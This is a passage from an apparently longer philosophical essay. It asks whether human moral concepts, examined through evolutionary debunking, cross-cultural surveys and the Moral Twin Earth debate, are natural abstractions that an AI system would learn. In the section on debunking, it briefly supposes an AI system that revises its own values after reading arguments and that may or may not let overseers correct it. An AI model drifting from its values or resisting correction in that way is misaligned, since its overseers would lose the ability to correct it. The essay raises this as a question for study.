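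where c is a small constant for joining the parts together. Simple wiring makes the first term small. The third could still be enormous, since it includes her language, her family and everything that has happened to her. Human values could therefore be as complex as Yudkowsky thinks even if the drives behind them fitted on a page.

The traders are in a better position than this formula suggests, because they already have extensive records of human life. They need almost no extra information about the experiences, and a short account of the drives might greatly improve their predictions. An engineer could also try to build similar drives into an AI system, which would be much easier than listing everything that people value. But the system would need something like a human upbringing to end up with similar values, and a circuit that can produce compassion can also produce spite.

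Simple wiring alone wouldn't lead the distant crew to develop concern for others, because a circuit that made others' suffering pleasant would be about as simple as one that made it painful. Something else, such as the benefits of living in a group, would have to favour the circuit that made it painful.

### Would moral truths bring minds together?

The distant crew would have a reason to share some of our moral concepts if there were moral truths that any intelligent mind could discover, as it could discover prime numbers. Realists about value believe that some evaluative truths hold independently of everyone's attitudes towards them, including the attitudes we would have after reflection. Sharon Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that realists cannot explain how natural selection is related to such truths.

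Street begins with judgments that people make in many cultures, for example that we owe more to our own children than to strangers and that we should repay good treatment. Creatures who made the opposite judgments, or who took the danger of a cliff as a reason to run off it, would have left few descendants. She thinks selection acted on tendencies simpler than moral principles, such as the pull a bird feels towards feeding its chicks, and that people later endorsed some of these tendencies in words.

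If selection had no connection with evaluative truth, most of our value judgments are probably wrong, since only a remarkable coincidence would make them right. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. A realist may reply that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp the truth. Street considers this bad science, because the judgments' effect on survival and reproduction explains why people make them, whether or not they are true. She concludes that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things, in which case the distant crew has no independent moral truths to find.

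Realists have answered in several ways. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) defends the claim that our moral attitudes track moral facts against the three main objections to it. David Enoch's answer does not rely on tracking. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed our ancestors towards judgments that promote survival, so their judgments would often be right even though no one had perceived a moral fact. The weakness of this reply is that selection would have led us to believe survival is good whether or not it was true.

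A third reply is that Street's argument proves too much. The Harvard course handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes this reply as common. If the argument defeats realism about reasons for action, it also defeats realism about reasons for belief, and it seems absurd that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. Street's defenders can point out that accurate beliefs about lions help animals avoid lions. This explains why selection would favour accurate beliefs, but not why evidence gives anyone a reason to believe something, so the reply still has some force.

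The dispute continues. According to *Reason monolithism* (2023), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's realism avoids Street's version of the dilemma because it does not need a tracking relation, but it faces a different version.

Even a realist who won this argument would have to show that other minds would find the evaluative truths. Many realists, whom Street calls non-naturalists, hold that evaluative facts play no part in causal explanations. If they are right, the distant crew could not infer these facts as hidden causes of what it observed. It would have to reach them by reasoning, as mathematicians reach theorems, and the conditions for a natural latent provide no evidence that it would.

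### What debunking means for alignment

Street's dilemma is one of a family of evolutionary debunking arguments, which use the origin of our values to challenge our reasons for holding them. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain the pattern with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief may still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. (One species of baobab is in fact native to Australia.)

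If people favour their relatives because selection favoured ancestors who did, an accurate concept of human values must still include favouring relatives. Evolutionary debunking arguments bear on whether developers, or the systems they build, should act on that value. The most ambitious of them imply that all our values are mistaken and that we cannot correct them. A developer could not avoid this problem by telling a system to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, because her preference for that instruction would be as suspect as the rest of her values.

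More modest arguments challenge particular values, such as vengefulness or the belief that human interests matter more than those of other animals. Dale and Saad argue that developers must take these arguments into account even if they only want a system to do what people prefer. People may prefer a system that considers the best evidence about where their values came from, or one that defers to experts who would reject some of those values.

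A system could also change its values if it encountered such arguments after training. Dale and Saad think it would be naive to try to hide the arguments, because a capable system could reconstruct them from premises scattered throughout any large body of text. Training the system to accept good debunking arguments is also risky. It might learn to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice comes from tribal instincts, then reject people's special concern for friends and family for the same reason.

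They conclude that it's better for a system to change its values too little than too much. Responding correctly to a debunking argument would not make a dangerous system safe, but responding badly could make almost any safe and powerful system dangerous. Overseers could correct excessive caution later if the system let them.

Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. In their illustration, developers take three copies of the language model GPT-4 and train one to respond as a utilitarian, one as a believer in strict moral duties and one as a defender of common sense. The developers then show them invented evidence that the human belief that early death is bad arose for reasons unrelated to any moral truth. The members vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing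 that the person is imaginary. If one member votes against, the parliament does nothing. Dale and Saad accept that this design would not suit a self-driving car on a motorway, where doing nothing can be as dangerous as a wrong decision.

The protection depends on the members making different mistakes. Suppose a bad argument persuades each of three members 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, it will persuade all three only once in 1,000 attempts. But if they always make the same errors, it will persuade all three once in 10 attempts, and the parliament will be no safer than a single member. Three copies of one model, with the same original training, could easily make mostly the same errors, even if they express very different opinions.

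## Measuring moral agreement and disagreement across societies

Moral codes differ between societies, between periods and between classes within one society, even though all humans share one evolutionary history. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), the philosopher J. L. Mackie used this variation in what he called the argument from relativity. He thought scientists disagree because they have too little evidence or draw speculative conclusions from it, but he doubted that moral disagreement arises in the same way. For example, people seem to approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society, rather than living that way because they first saw that monogamy was right. Mackie concluded that moral codes probably reflect ways of life rather than perceptions of objective values.

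The standard reply is that societies often apply the same principles but hold different beliefs or live in different circumstances. People who believe a curse killed a child may punish the supposed witch for the same reason others punish a poisoner. Desert travellers may have strict rules about sharing water that would be pointless beside a lake. Mackie accepted that this explains some of the variation, but he thought people often judge something right or wrong because of their immediate response to it, without applying a general principle, and that these responses differ too.

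Mackie could be right that there are no objective values even if moral concepts are natural abstractions, just as law can be a natural abstraction even though people make laws. Moral disagreement is evidence against a moral concept being a natural abstraction only if the people who disagree have different concepts.

### Using one concept to disagree

Suppose two neighbours agree that a law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets restricts liberty and prevents deaths, but disagree about which matters more. Each can predict the other's arguments about helmets, and probably about seat belts too. They share the concept of liberty but give it different weights.

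Now suppose they argue about whether a man who can't afford a bus ticket is free to leave town. He says yes because nobody is stopping the man, and she says no because the man has no way to go. This time they disagree about what liberty is, so an observer would have to know which neighbour was speaking to predict anything from the word.

In 1956, the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the term "essentially contested concepts" for concepts such as democracy, art and social justice. Applying such a concept to something expresses approval, and people can reasonably rank the concept's several parts differently. One person may call a country democratic because voters can remove its government, while another may say it isn't because ordinary citizens have little part in decisions. Gallie added that people on each side know others dispute their usage, and that all of them trace the concept back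 to an exemplar whose authority they accept. Without a shared exemplar, they might be using the same word for different concepts.

People who contest a concept in this way can understand each other well, so this isn't the persistent confusion that Wentworth regards as a sign of a bad abstraction. The list of parts could be a natural latent over many people's judgments even if no ranking of the parts were. But Gallie's test depends on finding the exemplar, and it is hard to say what exemplar everyone who uses the word "fair" has accepted. (Whether two communities' moral words refer to one property is a further question.)

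Researchers have found much more agreement about which considerations count than about how much each one counts.

### Which considerations count

C. S. Lewis thought human morality had been broadly similar across cultures and periods, and he collected quotations from many traditions. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes, the quotations illustrate the claim but don't establish it, and someone looking for differences could have made an equally long collection.

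Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, used a sample instead. They chose 60 societies from an archive of ethnographies, meaning anthropologists' descriptions of how people live. The sample covers six regions, and its design limits how far neighbouring societies count as separate evidence of the same tradition. They looked for moral judgments about seven kinds of behaviour, including helping one's family, returning favours and respecting other people's property. Their theory is that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. (Whether any society of agents would value cooperation is a separate question.)

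The 3,460 paragraphs contained 962 judgments about the seven behaviours, of which 961 were favourable. The exception concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk, however, recorded approval of respect for property.

On average, a society's records contained favourable judgments about only 4.4 of the seven behaviours. Some of the gaps are probably judgments that ethnographers didn't write down, since more of the seven values appeared in the records of societies with more paragraphs in the archive.

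The main weakness is that the categories are broad, which makes agreement easier to find. Curry and colleagues counted both taking revenge and forgiving someone who apologises as reciprocity, so a society that praises vengeance and one that praises forgiveness appear to agree. They also treated a bare mention of "property rights" as approval. They acknowledge that societies differed over who could own what, including whether people could own each other. Narrower categories reveal more disagreement. In earlier surveys they cite, 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge, and only 38 of 168 societies made vengeance by a family group a moral duty.

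Broad categories can make societies seem to agree more than they do. The researchers' codebook gives nine examples of helping one's family, such as caring for a frail relative and avenging a dead one. Suppose each society has a 20% chance of approving of each example, independently of the others. The chance that it approves of at least one is then 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%, so researchers could find "family values" nearly everywhere even if only one society in five approved of each example. The actual figure for family was 78%. However, the strongest part of the researchers' evidence is that they found almost no condemnation of the seven behaviours, which breadth alone doesn't explain.

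The list of seven may also be incomplete. In comments published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people everywhere moralize sex and care about how others treat the dead. He was also unsure what would refute the theory, because it makes no specific claims about which parts of morality are innate, learned or a matter of personal choice. The philosopher David Wong suggested that ideals of a worthwhile life can require more than cooperation does, and that the concept of cooperation may be too broad to determine which forms of it suit which conditions.

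*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the survey to 256 societies by using software to count words associated with moral values. Its dictionary lists "gallant" under heroism and "equal share" under fairness. This method can't distinguish a passage that praises helping one's family from one that condemns it. It also produces many false positives. Of the paragraphs that people had already coded by hand, 138 expressed family values. A model based on the word counts picked out 579, of which only 110 were correct.

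The table compares the two methods on the same 60 societies.

| Value | Found by hand | Predicted from word counts |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% |
| Group loyalty | 73% | 95% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% |
| Bravery (the word list adds generosity) | 53% | 92% |
| Respect for superiors | 58% | 92% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% |
| Property | 90% | 85% |

Alfano and colleagues argue that the values are probably about as common in the 196 additional societies as in the original 60, because the word counts were similar in both groups. This inference is plausible if the method makes the same errors in both groups, but nobody has checked by coding the additional societies by hand.

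Alfano and colleagues also report apparent counter-examples. Pashtun children were encouraged to steal, as a sign of self-reliance, and Bedouin were proud of taking an enemy's cattle. The !Kung San of southern Africa attached no value to fighting, had no ideal of brave masculinity, and admired healers instead. They think that in such cases one shared value competes with another. This explanation fits the thefts better than it fits the !Kung. People admired the thefts for their daring, but the !Kung's ethnographer described no respect for fighting that another value could have outweighed.

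Both surveys rely on outsiders' descriptions, most of them in English. An ethnographer who writes "loyalty" may be fitting a local idea to the nearest English word, so some of the agreement the surveys found may be among ethnographers rather than among the societies they describe.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz avoided this problem by asking people directly. In research published in 1992, people in 20 countries, mostly students and teachers, rated 56 values such as "social justice" and "obedience" as guiding principles in their lives. The scale ran from −1, for a value they opposed, to 7, for one of supreme importance. Schwartz grouped the values into ten types: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. In most samples these formed a rough circle. People who rated one type highly tended to rate its neighbours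 highly too, and to rate the types on the opposite side lower. For example, universalism, which includes concern for all people and for nature, lies opposite power.

This suggests that people in many countries experience the same conflicts between values, even if they resolve them differently. Schwartz and Anat Bardi later found that benevolence usually ranked near the top and power near the bottom, so average weights also agree to some extent. But two people can both rate "social justice" a 6 when one means equal incomes and the other means equal treatment by the courts. The abstract list also worked less well in some places, including parts of sub-Saharan Africa, and Schwartz later wrote a questionnaire that describes concrete people instead.

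### How much each consideration counts

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is the largest study of moral weights. Visitors to a website chose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age and sex, and whether they were crossing legally.

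Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare younger characters than older ones, so they spared the young about three times in four. Among the nearly half a million visitors who also gave personal details, age, sex, income, education, politics and religion affected how strong the preferences were but reversed none of them.

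Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by their preferences into western, eastern and southern clusters. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the eastern cluster and stronger in the southern one. The participants were people who chose to visit the website. They could only choose between two outcomes, so nobody could say that a factor such as age should be ignored, even though a German ethics commission had said in 2017 that self-driving cars must not distinguish between people by age or other personal features.

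The same website offered the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone intervenes. In Switch, the person can divert it onto a track where it will kill one worker. Loop is the same, except that the trolley would still reach the five if the one worker's body didn't stop it. In Footbridge, the person has to push a large man into the trolley's path. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people. On average, 81% of a country's participants accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. All 42 countries ranked the three cases in this order, but the levels of acceptance varied widely. For example, participants in China and Japan were much less willing to sacrifice anyone than those in the United States.

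Acceptance of the sacrifice was higher in countries where people can easily form new relationships, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67. Awad and colleagues suggest this is because losing a friend's trust does more harm where friends are hard to replace, and other research has found that people put less trust in someone who endorses the sacrifice. This explanation resembles the standard reply to Mackie, since different circumstances would explain the different judgments. It would also mean that the answers partly measure what people feel safe saying. About a third of the participants were young, college-educated men, so the samples may be more alike than the countries are.

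Economic games measure what people do when money is at stake. In research first published in 2001, Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money with another, who can accept the offer or refuse it and leave both with nothing. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru, who almost never refused a low offer, to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Some Au and Gnau players in Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates a burdensome debt. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and gained more from working with non-relatives. Behavior in all 15 societies differed from that of purely selfish players.

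Most of these samples had only a few dozen people. The players may also have had different everyday situations in mind. Orma players in Kenya compared a related game to *harambee*, their practice of contributing to village projects such as schools. A low offer may therefore reflect a different understanding of the game rather than less concern for fairness.

People within a single society also choose between versions of fairness. In another comment on Curry and colleagues' study, Robert Kurzban and Kristopher Smith describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other to earn a shared sum. The player who did more work thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to the work, while the other thought equal shares were fairer.

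Some weights do seem to be widely shared. An earlier study listed by Curry and colleagues found general agreement among people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia about how serious various anti-social acts are and how much to punish them. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin, 2021), a review of the wider literature, concludes that several kinds of morality are probably universal but each society emphasizes some more than others.

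### Does an accident deserve blame?

Most people in large industrial societies blame someone less for accidental harm than for deliberate harm. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) tested whether this is true elsewhere. They told 322 people in eight small-scale societies, Los Angeles and a Ukrainian village stories about theft, physical harm, poisoning and eating forbidden food, done either deliberately or by accident. Every society made some allowance for intentions or other mitigating circumstances, but the size of the allowance varied greatly. Intentions affected judgments a lot in Los Angeles and very little on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Awad and colleagues summarize this research as showing that the distinction between accidental and intentional wrongs disappears in some small-scale societies.

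The study had about 30 participants per society and used only a few stories, so it can't measure any one society precisely. In parts of the Pacific, people consider it improper to speculate about what others are thinking, so some participants may have disregarded the stated intentions.

The ratings are consistent with two interpretations. If blaming someone partly means holding them responsible for an intention, people who ignore intentions have a different concept of blame. If intention is only one of several things that affect blame, they may have the same concept and give intention almost no weight. It would help to know whether people on Yasawa understand that an outsider who says "he didn't mean to" is offering an excuse, even if they reject it.

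### Do people agree beneath their politics?

Joe Edelman, a co-founder of the Meaning Alignment Institute, thinks people disagree much less about values than about policies. In an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Aligning society with our deepest values and sources of meaning* (2024), he distinguishes values from political slogans and from norms that people want everyone to follow. By values he means "sources of meaning", ways of living that people find meaningful themselves, such as being honest with friends. The slogan "My body, my choice" divides Americans, but he found that few of them object to the idea that people grow by wrestling with their own decisions.

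Edelman's evidence comes from an exercise his team ran with a grant from OpenAI. The participants were Americans, half Republicans and half Democrats, who considered cases such as what ChatGPT should say to a young Christian woman thinking about an abortion. A chatbot spent about eight minutes asking each participant what mattered most in the case and wrote the answer on a card. Participants then read other people's cards, along with invented stories in which someone moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. He reports that many participants found values they considered wiser than their own, and that these values were more alike than the ones they had started with.

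The procedure makes agreement easier to reach. The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, pointed out that the new wording of the abortion value omits the conclusion. Two people can both want the woman to wrestle with her decision and still disagree about whether the law should let her have an abortion. The stories also present a change of values as a gain in wisdom, which may encourage participants to agree. Republicans and Democrats also grew up in the same country, so agreement between them may not extend to other societies.

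Greenberg also suggested a disagreement that seemed more basic. Some of his acquaintances think that dying instantly and painlessly would be terrible for them, while others think it would be bad only for the people they left behind. Edelman replied that this did not seem to be a difference in values as he uses the term, which protects his claim by narrowing it. He did accept that some people find security especially meaningful and others daring, and said that most people can appreciate both to different degrees. Such differences in degree are enough to make people support opposite policies.

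### Predicting one society from another

A natural latent over societies would have to be redundant, meaning recoverable from any one society or batch of societies. The list of shared considerations comes fairly close. One society's records contain on average only 4.4 of Curry and colleagues' seven values, but an observer can combine societies. Fairness, the rarest value, appeared in 15% of societies. If societies are independent, a sample of 20 has a 1 − 0.85²⁰ = 96% chance of including at least one that records fairness, and the other six values are almost certain to appear. This result depends on using broad categories. If revenge and forgiveness were separate entries, societies would differ over what belonged on the list.

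The weights societies give to values are much less redundant. Wong gives the example of a son whose father has stolen a sheep. Confucius said the son should not report him, while the later Confucian Xunzi taught that a son should follow righteousness when it conflicts with obeying his father. Both men recognized duties to family and to justice. Suppose half of all societies put family first and half put justice first, independently of one another. After studying one society, an observer would still have a full bit of uncertainty about which duty the next puts first.

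The trolley results fall between these extremes. Data from any one of the 42 countries would show the order of the three cases, but not how many people in other countries would push the man. In this respect, the order is like the median of Carol's coin flips.

Averaging improves redundancy here too, because two large random batches of societies should have similar average weights. But the average offer in the ultimatum game would poorly predict what either the Machiguenga or the people of Lamalera offer. The average would also fail to mediate between neighbouring societies. Awad and colleagues found that Scandinavian countries formed their own group within the western cluster, so someone who knew the worldwide average could still learn about Norway by studying Sweden.

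Within one society, the weights may be close to a natural latent over large groups of people, at least where its members don't divide into factions. A system that learned from a single society could then acquire that society's answer for the son. A system that learned from all of them could know that both duties matter and still be unable to advise him until someone decided whose weights it should use. (Whether the disagreement would survive reflection is a question about idealized values.)

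## Checking whether moral words pick out a natural kind

A society that puts family first and one that puts justice first may each have a word that we would translate as "good". Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether two such words refer to the same thing. This debate predates the idea of a natural abstraction and is closely related to it, although "natural" has several meanings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism*, some philosophers call a property natural if it has causal or explanatory power. By that standard, weighing between 3 and 4 kilograms is a natural property because it affects a scale's reading, but we don't need a noun for everything in that range. The term "natural kind" is narrower and covers categories, such as gold and tigers, that support reliable generalizations about their members.

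### Goodness as a cluster, like a species

*How to Be a Moral Realist* (Boyd, 1988) proposes that goodness is much like a natural kind. Biologists can't define a species by a formula, the way chemists can define water. The members of a species share many features of anatomy and behaviour, though some members lack some of them. These features stay together partly because interbreeding spreads the same genes through the population. Boyd calls this a homeostatic property cluster, a set of properties that occur together because they support one another or because some underlying mechanism maintains them. Such clusters have fuzzy borders, as bleggs do, and he argues that sharpening the borders would make the categories worse. Evolution produces populations that are partway to becoming new species, and a definition that assigned each of them to exactly one species would hide this.

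On Boyd's account, people have a number of basic needs, probably including friendship, cooperation, control over their own lives, art and exercise. Satisfying one need in moderation tends to help satisfy the others, including other people's needs. Mutual respect, democracy and access to education help keep this cluster of goods together. An action or policy is good to the extent that it promotes these goods or strengthens what unifies them. Boyd compares balancing the goods to designing a car, where comfort, economy and performance conflict at the extremes but a good engineer can improve them together. He thinks only research and experience can show what belongs in the cluster. For example, nobody could have understood how democracy affects the other goods before the first limited democracies existed.

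Whether such a cluster is a natural latent depends partly on what causes its goods to occur together. If mutual respect improves both friendship and health, and nothing else connects them, the level of respect mediates between them. If friendship also improves health directly, someone who knows how respectful a community is can still learn about its health from its friendships, so respect no longer mediates between them. The pattern of which goods occur together is a better candidate for a natural latent, because an observer might learn it from any large batch of communities.

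Boyd also has to explain how the word "good" comes to refer to the cluster. He thinks, roughly, that a term refers to a kind if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that kind. These mechanisms include ways of recognizing clear cases, the teaching of roughly true beliefs, and deference to experts. Speakers can refer to a kind even if they are badly wrong about it. Biologists before Darwin referred to species even though nearly all of them thought God had designed each one. Likewise, people who think goodness is whatever God wills can refer to Boyd's cluster, as long as facts about human well-being influence what they call good.

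One objection is that moral language often follows the interests of the powerful. When people in the sixteenth century spoke of the divine right of kings, the well-being of kings and aristocrats seems to have regulated their use of "right". Boyd replies that the doctrine could persuade people, and so help kings, only because people in other contexts used talk of rights to discuss ordinary people's real needs.

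If Boyd's cluster exists, representing it would help a system trained only to predict human societies. But Boyd accepts that a nonhuman mind could understand the facts about goodness and be "entirely indifferent" to them. Most people rely on sympathy to recognize what others need, and sympathy also makes them care, so callous people usually understand less. A mind that relied on a theory of human psychology instead could understand without caring, and Boyd suspects that some con artists do.

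Boyd also describes how his proposal could fail. Human goods might have two or more stable arrangements, each neglecting some of the goods. Each community's upbringing could then strengthen the needs that its own arrangement favours, so its members would find that arrangement more satisfying. Boyd thinks people should in that case distinguish two senses of "good". An observer would have to learn both senses to predict both kinds of community.

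### Two communities that seem to disagree

In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (1996), Horgan and Timmons argue that Boyd's account of reference fails even if he is right about human goods. They adapt Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. The inhabitants call it "water". If one of them says "water is XYZ" and an Earthling says "water is H₂O", they don't disagree, because they are talking about different liquids.

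Horgan and Timmons first applied this to moral words in a case they called Moral Twin Earth, and retold it in 1996 with Martians. The argument has five steps.

1. On Earth, the property that regulates the use of "right" concerns consequences, such as how much happiness an act produces.
2. On Moral Twin Earth, people also use "right" to advise, criticize and decide what to do, but the property that regulates it concerns duties, such as never treating a person merely as a means.
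3. If a word refers to whatever regulates its use, the two communities' words refer to different properties.
4. An Earthling who says it is right to kill one person to save five, and a Twin Earthling who says it isn't, could therefore both be correct, with no disagreement between them.
5. But they do seem to disagree. If the two communities met, they would translate each other's moral words and argue about such cases.

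The argument challenges the third step's assumption that causal regulation determines reference. Even if it succeeds, human goods may still form a cluster, as Boyd claims, and both communities' properties may still be natural. Horgan and Timmons treat the intuition in the fifth step as strong evidence about meaning but accept that other evidence could outweigh it.

Horgan and Timmons think similar cases probably exist on Earth. Putnam's colleague Robert Nozick held that all government spending on welfare was wrong. By Putnam's account, this included spending on public schools, even if poor children would grow up illiterate without them. Putnam thought Nozick had given too little argument for an absolute right to property. Both had considered the question at length, and Horgan and Timmons doubt that further reflection would have led them to agree. If different properties regulated the two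 men's use of "wrong", Boyd's account implies that they meant different things by the word and weren't really disagreeing. Boyd would probably deny this, since he thinks almost all ordinary moral disagreements would disappear if people agreed about the nonmoral facts.

Another reply is that the role moral words share in both communities determines what they refer to. For instance, both communities accept that if an act is wrong, all things considered, one ought not to do it. Horgan and Timmons answer that such platitudes have too little content to pick out any particular property.

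Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, argues that the objection never applied to Boyd, because his theory includes an epistemic constraint on reference. For Boyd, a word refers to a property only if the property influences how people use the word and that use gives them a way of learning about the property.

*Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* proposes that "good" works like "big", whose standard depends on the kind of thing being described. A morally good human being is good as a human being, so facts about humans determine what the word refers to. Two human communities would then share a standard even if they had very different moral beliefs. Darwin's intelligent bees would presumably have their own standard.

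A system that had to predict people on both planets would need to represent the two properties separately. It could use a single representation for the role of moral words, because people on both planets criticize others for doing what they call wrong. That role is a better candidate for a natural abstraction than either property, but a system that represented only the role could not determine which acts were right.

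### Words drawn to natural properties

The most discussed reply to Moral Twin Earth draws on the philosopher David Lewis's work on meaning. Any record of how people have used a word fits many properties. For example, everything that people have called green so far also fits the property of being green until 2100 and blue afterwards. Lewis suggested that a word refers to the property that best combines naturalness with fit to how people use the word. On this view, natural properties are "reference magnets", meaning that a word can refer to one even if people's use of the word fits it only roughly. Mark van Roojen, and later Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson, applied the idea to moral words. If one moral property is much more natural than its rivals, people in both communities may be referring to it, in which case their disagreement is real.

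Suppose that each community judges the same 100 acts. Earth's verdicts always match the consequences property, and Moral Twin Earth's always match the duties property. The two properties coincide on 85 of the acts and differ on the other 15. If the consequences property is natural enough to outweigh 15 mismatches, both words refer to it, and the Twin Earthlings are wrong about those 15 acts. If the duties property is natural enough instead, both words refer to that, and the Earthlings are wrong about them. If neither is, each word refers to its own community's property and the objection stands.

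The reply therefore needs independent evidence that one of the properties is more natural. The intuition that the communities disagree cannot provide it, because people would have the same intuition whichever property was more natural. Lewis's own standard does not help much either. He thought the most natural properties were those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and that the longer a property's definition in terms of these, the less natural it was. Both moral properties would have very long definitions, and nobody can say which is shorter.

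Defenders can instead say that a property is natural if it is important to the explanations in some field. Boyd's cluster might qualify in the social sciences, if research showed that human goods do support one another. Choosing ethics as the field is less convincing, because the question is whether the two communities' ethics have the same subject.

Williams's *Normative Reference Magnets* (2018) explains the shared reference differently. It starts from radical interpretation, which holds roughly that people's words and thoughts mean whatever makes the best sense of them, and adds assumptions about what is in fact right or reasonable. Anyone trying to work out what Nadia wanted had to make similar assumptions.

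However, a word's reference may make little difference to a learner trained only to predict. Suppose the consequences property is the magnet, and developers train a system to predict the verdicts on Moral Twin Earth. A system that used the consequences property would mispredict 15 verdicts in every 100, and one that used the duties property would mispredict none, so training would favour the duties property. The system's word "right" might still refer to the consequences property, as the Twin Earthlings' word does, but the system would repeat their mistakes.

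### Choosing between rival concepts

Matti Eklund's *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) asks whether other communities could have concepts that guide action as ours do but apply to different acts. If they could, we seem to face the question of which concepts to use. Clarke-Doane's *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026) develops a related challenge to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who thinks we know many moral truths that don't depend on our minds.

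A traveller might know every moral fact that people on either planet have words for. She knows that she ought to kill one person to save five, and that she ought* not to, where "ought*" is the Twin Earth concept. According to Clarke-Doane, she still has to decide which to follow. The fact that she ought to do what she ought to do doesn't settle it, because she also ought* to do what she ought* to do. Nor can she settle it by asking which concept is better, since "better" belongs to one of the two sets of concepts.

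Williamson suggests that one community's concept may be more natural. Clarke-Doane replies that if naturalness is purely descriptive, it doesn't settle what the traveller should do. In an example he borrows from Eklund, two communities have different concepts of "tasty", and one concept matches the presence of a certain chemical element in food. This wouldn't show that the people with that concept have better taste. If naturalness is instead evaluative, the Twin Earthlings have their own version of it, and the traveller still has to choose between the two versions.

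Clarke-Doane thinks that, for a similar reason, it doesn't help to reply that nobody who fully understands "ought" has any further question about what to do. If it is a fact that knowing what we ought to do settles the matter, the Twin Earthlings have a corresponding fact about what settles* it. If "settles" expresses a commitment, then a commitment rather than her knowledge has ended the traveller's deliberation.

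The argument may prove less than he thinks. Someone who accepts the premises of a valid argument can always ask whether to accept its conclusion, and more premises won't force him to accept it. Few people infer from this that we can't use logic to decide what to conclude. But the traveller's case differs in one respect, because she knows of a rival concept that would guide her differently.

A system trained to predict people on both planets could learn as much as the traveller knows without having to choose between the two concepts. If developers wanted it to act, they would have to choose one for it. They might find that the network represents one concept more simply, which would make that concept easier to use as a goal. Developers would then have a good engineering reason to prefer it, but little reason to think that acting on it would be right.

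### Learning "cruel" from the outside

"Good" and "right" give little description of an act. "Cruel" and "courageous" describe as well as evaluate, and philosophers call such concepts thick. R. M. Hare thought we could separate the description from the evaluation. On his view, "cruel" might describe an act as deliberately causing suffering and also condemn it. An outsider could then learn the description without the condemnation, much as she might learn the word "blue".

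John McDowell doubted in 1981 that this separation is always possible. Cruel acts include beating a dog, mimicking someone's stammer and reading a friend's love letter aloud at a party, while a dentist who knowingly hurts a patient is usually not cruel. If McDowell is right, an outsider who didn't understand why people object to cruelty might see no pattern in the bodily movements these acts involve, and so be unable to classify new cases.

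But people can understand an evaluation without sharing it. Bernard Williams, who popularized the term "thick" in 1985, thought that a sympathetic observer could learn to anticipate how people would use a thick concept without adopting it. A school bully may know very well which remark will be cruel, and may choose it for that reason. A learner trained to predict people could acquire the same skill from records of what people do and how others react. "Cruel" may therefore be a natural abstraction for observers who see those reactions, even if it isn't one for observers who see only movements.

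"Courageous" is harder to learn than "facing danger" because people judge danger and the reasons for facing it differently. Most people would agree that a bank robber who walks past armed guards is facing danger. Some would call him courageous, while others would say that courage requires a worthy aim. The Chuuk, who admired open theft because it showed fearlessness, might call him courageous. An outsider can learn to recognize who is facing danger from almost any society, but needs to know whose standards apply to predict who will be called courageous.

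People can also understand a thick concept and refuse to use it. When a barrister asked Oscar Wilde in 1895 whether a story was blasphemous, Wilde answered that "blasphemous" was not a word of his. He knew which stories other people would call blasphemous. A system trained on those people's conversations could learn to apply the word as accurately as a believer, but its accuracy would not be evidence that anyone should judge stories that way.

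### Where natural kinds and natural latents part

Boyd's clusters are the closest match to natural latents. In both cases, facts about the world determine which categories work, so people with different theories can converge on the same ones. But a cluster needs a causal explanation of why its properties occur together, whereas a natural latent needs only the right pattern of probabilities. Boyd later added that a cluster can remain the same while its properties change, as a species can. So a summary of the goods that go together in one century might fail in the next.

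Lewis's idea of naturalness is further from that of a natural latent. On his view, a property's naturalness does not depend on how an observer divides up the world, while a natural latent is always defined relative to a particular set of observations. Temperature is less natural than electric charge by Lewis's standard, because it takes longer to define in terms of fundamental physics, yet it is one of the best examples of a natural latent. Reference magnetism also allows a whole community to be wrong about what is right, but a natural latent over the community's verdicts would include any mistake its members consistently made.

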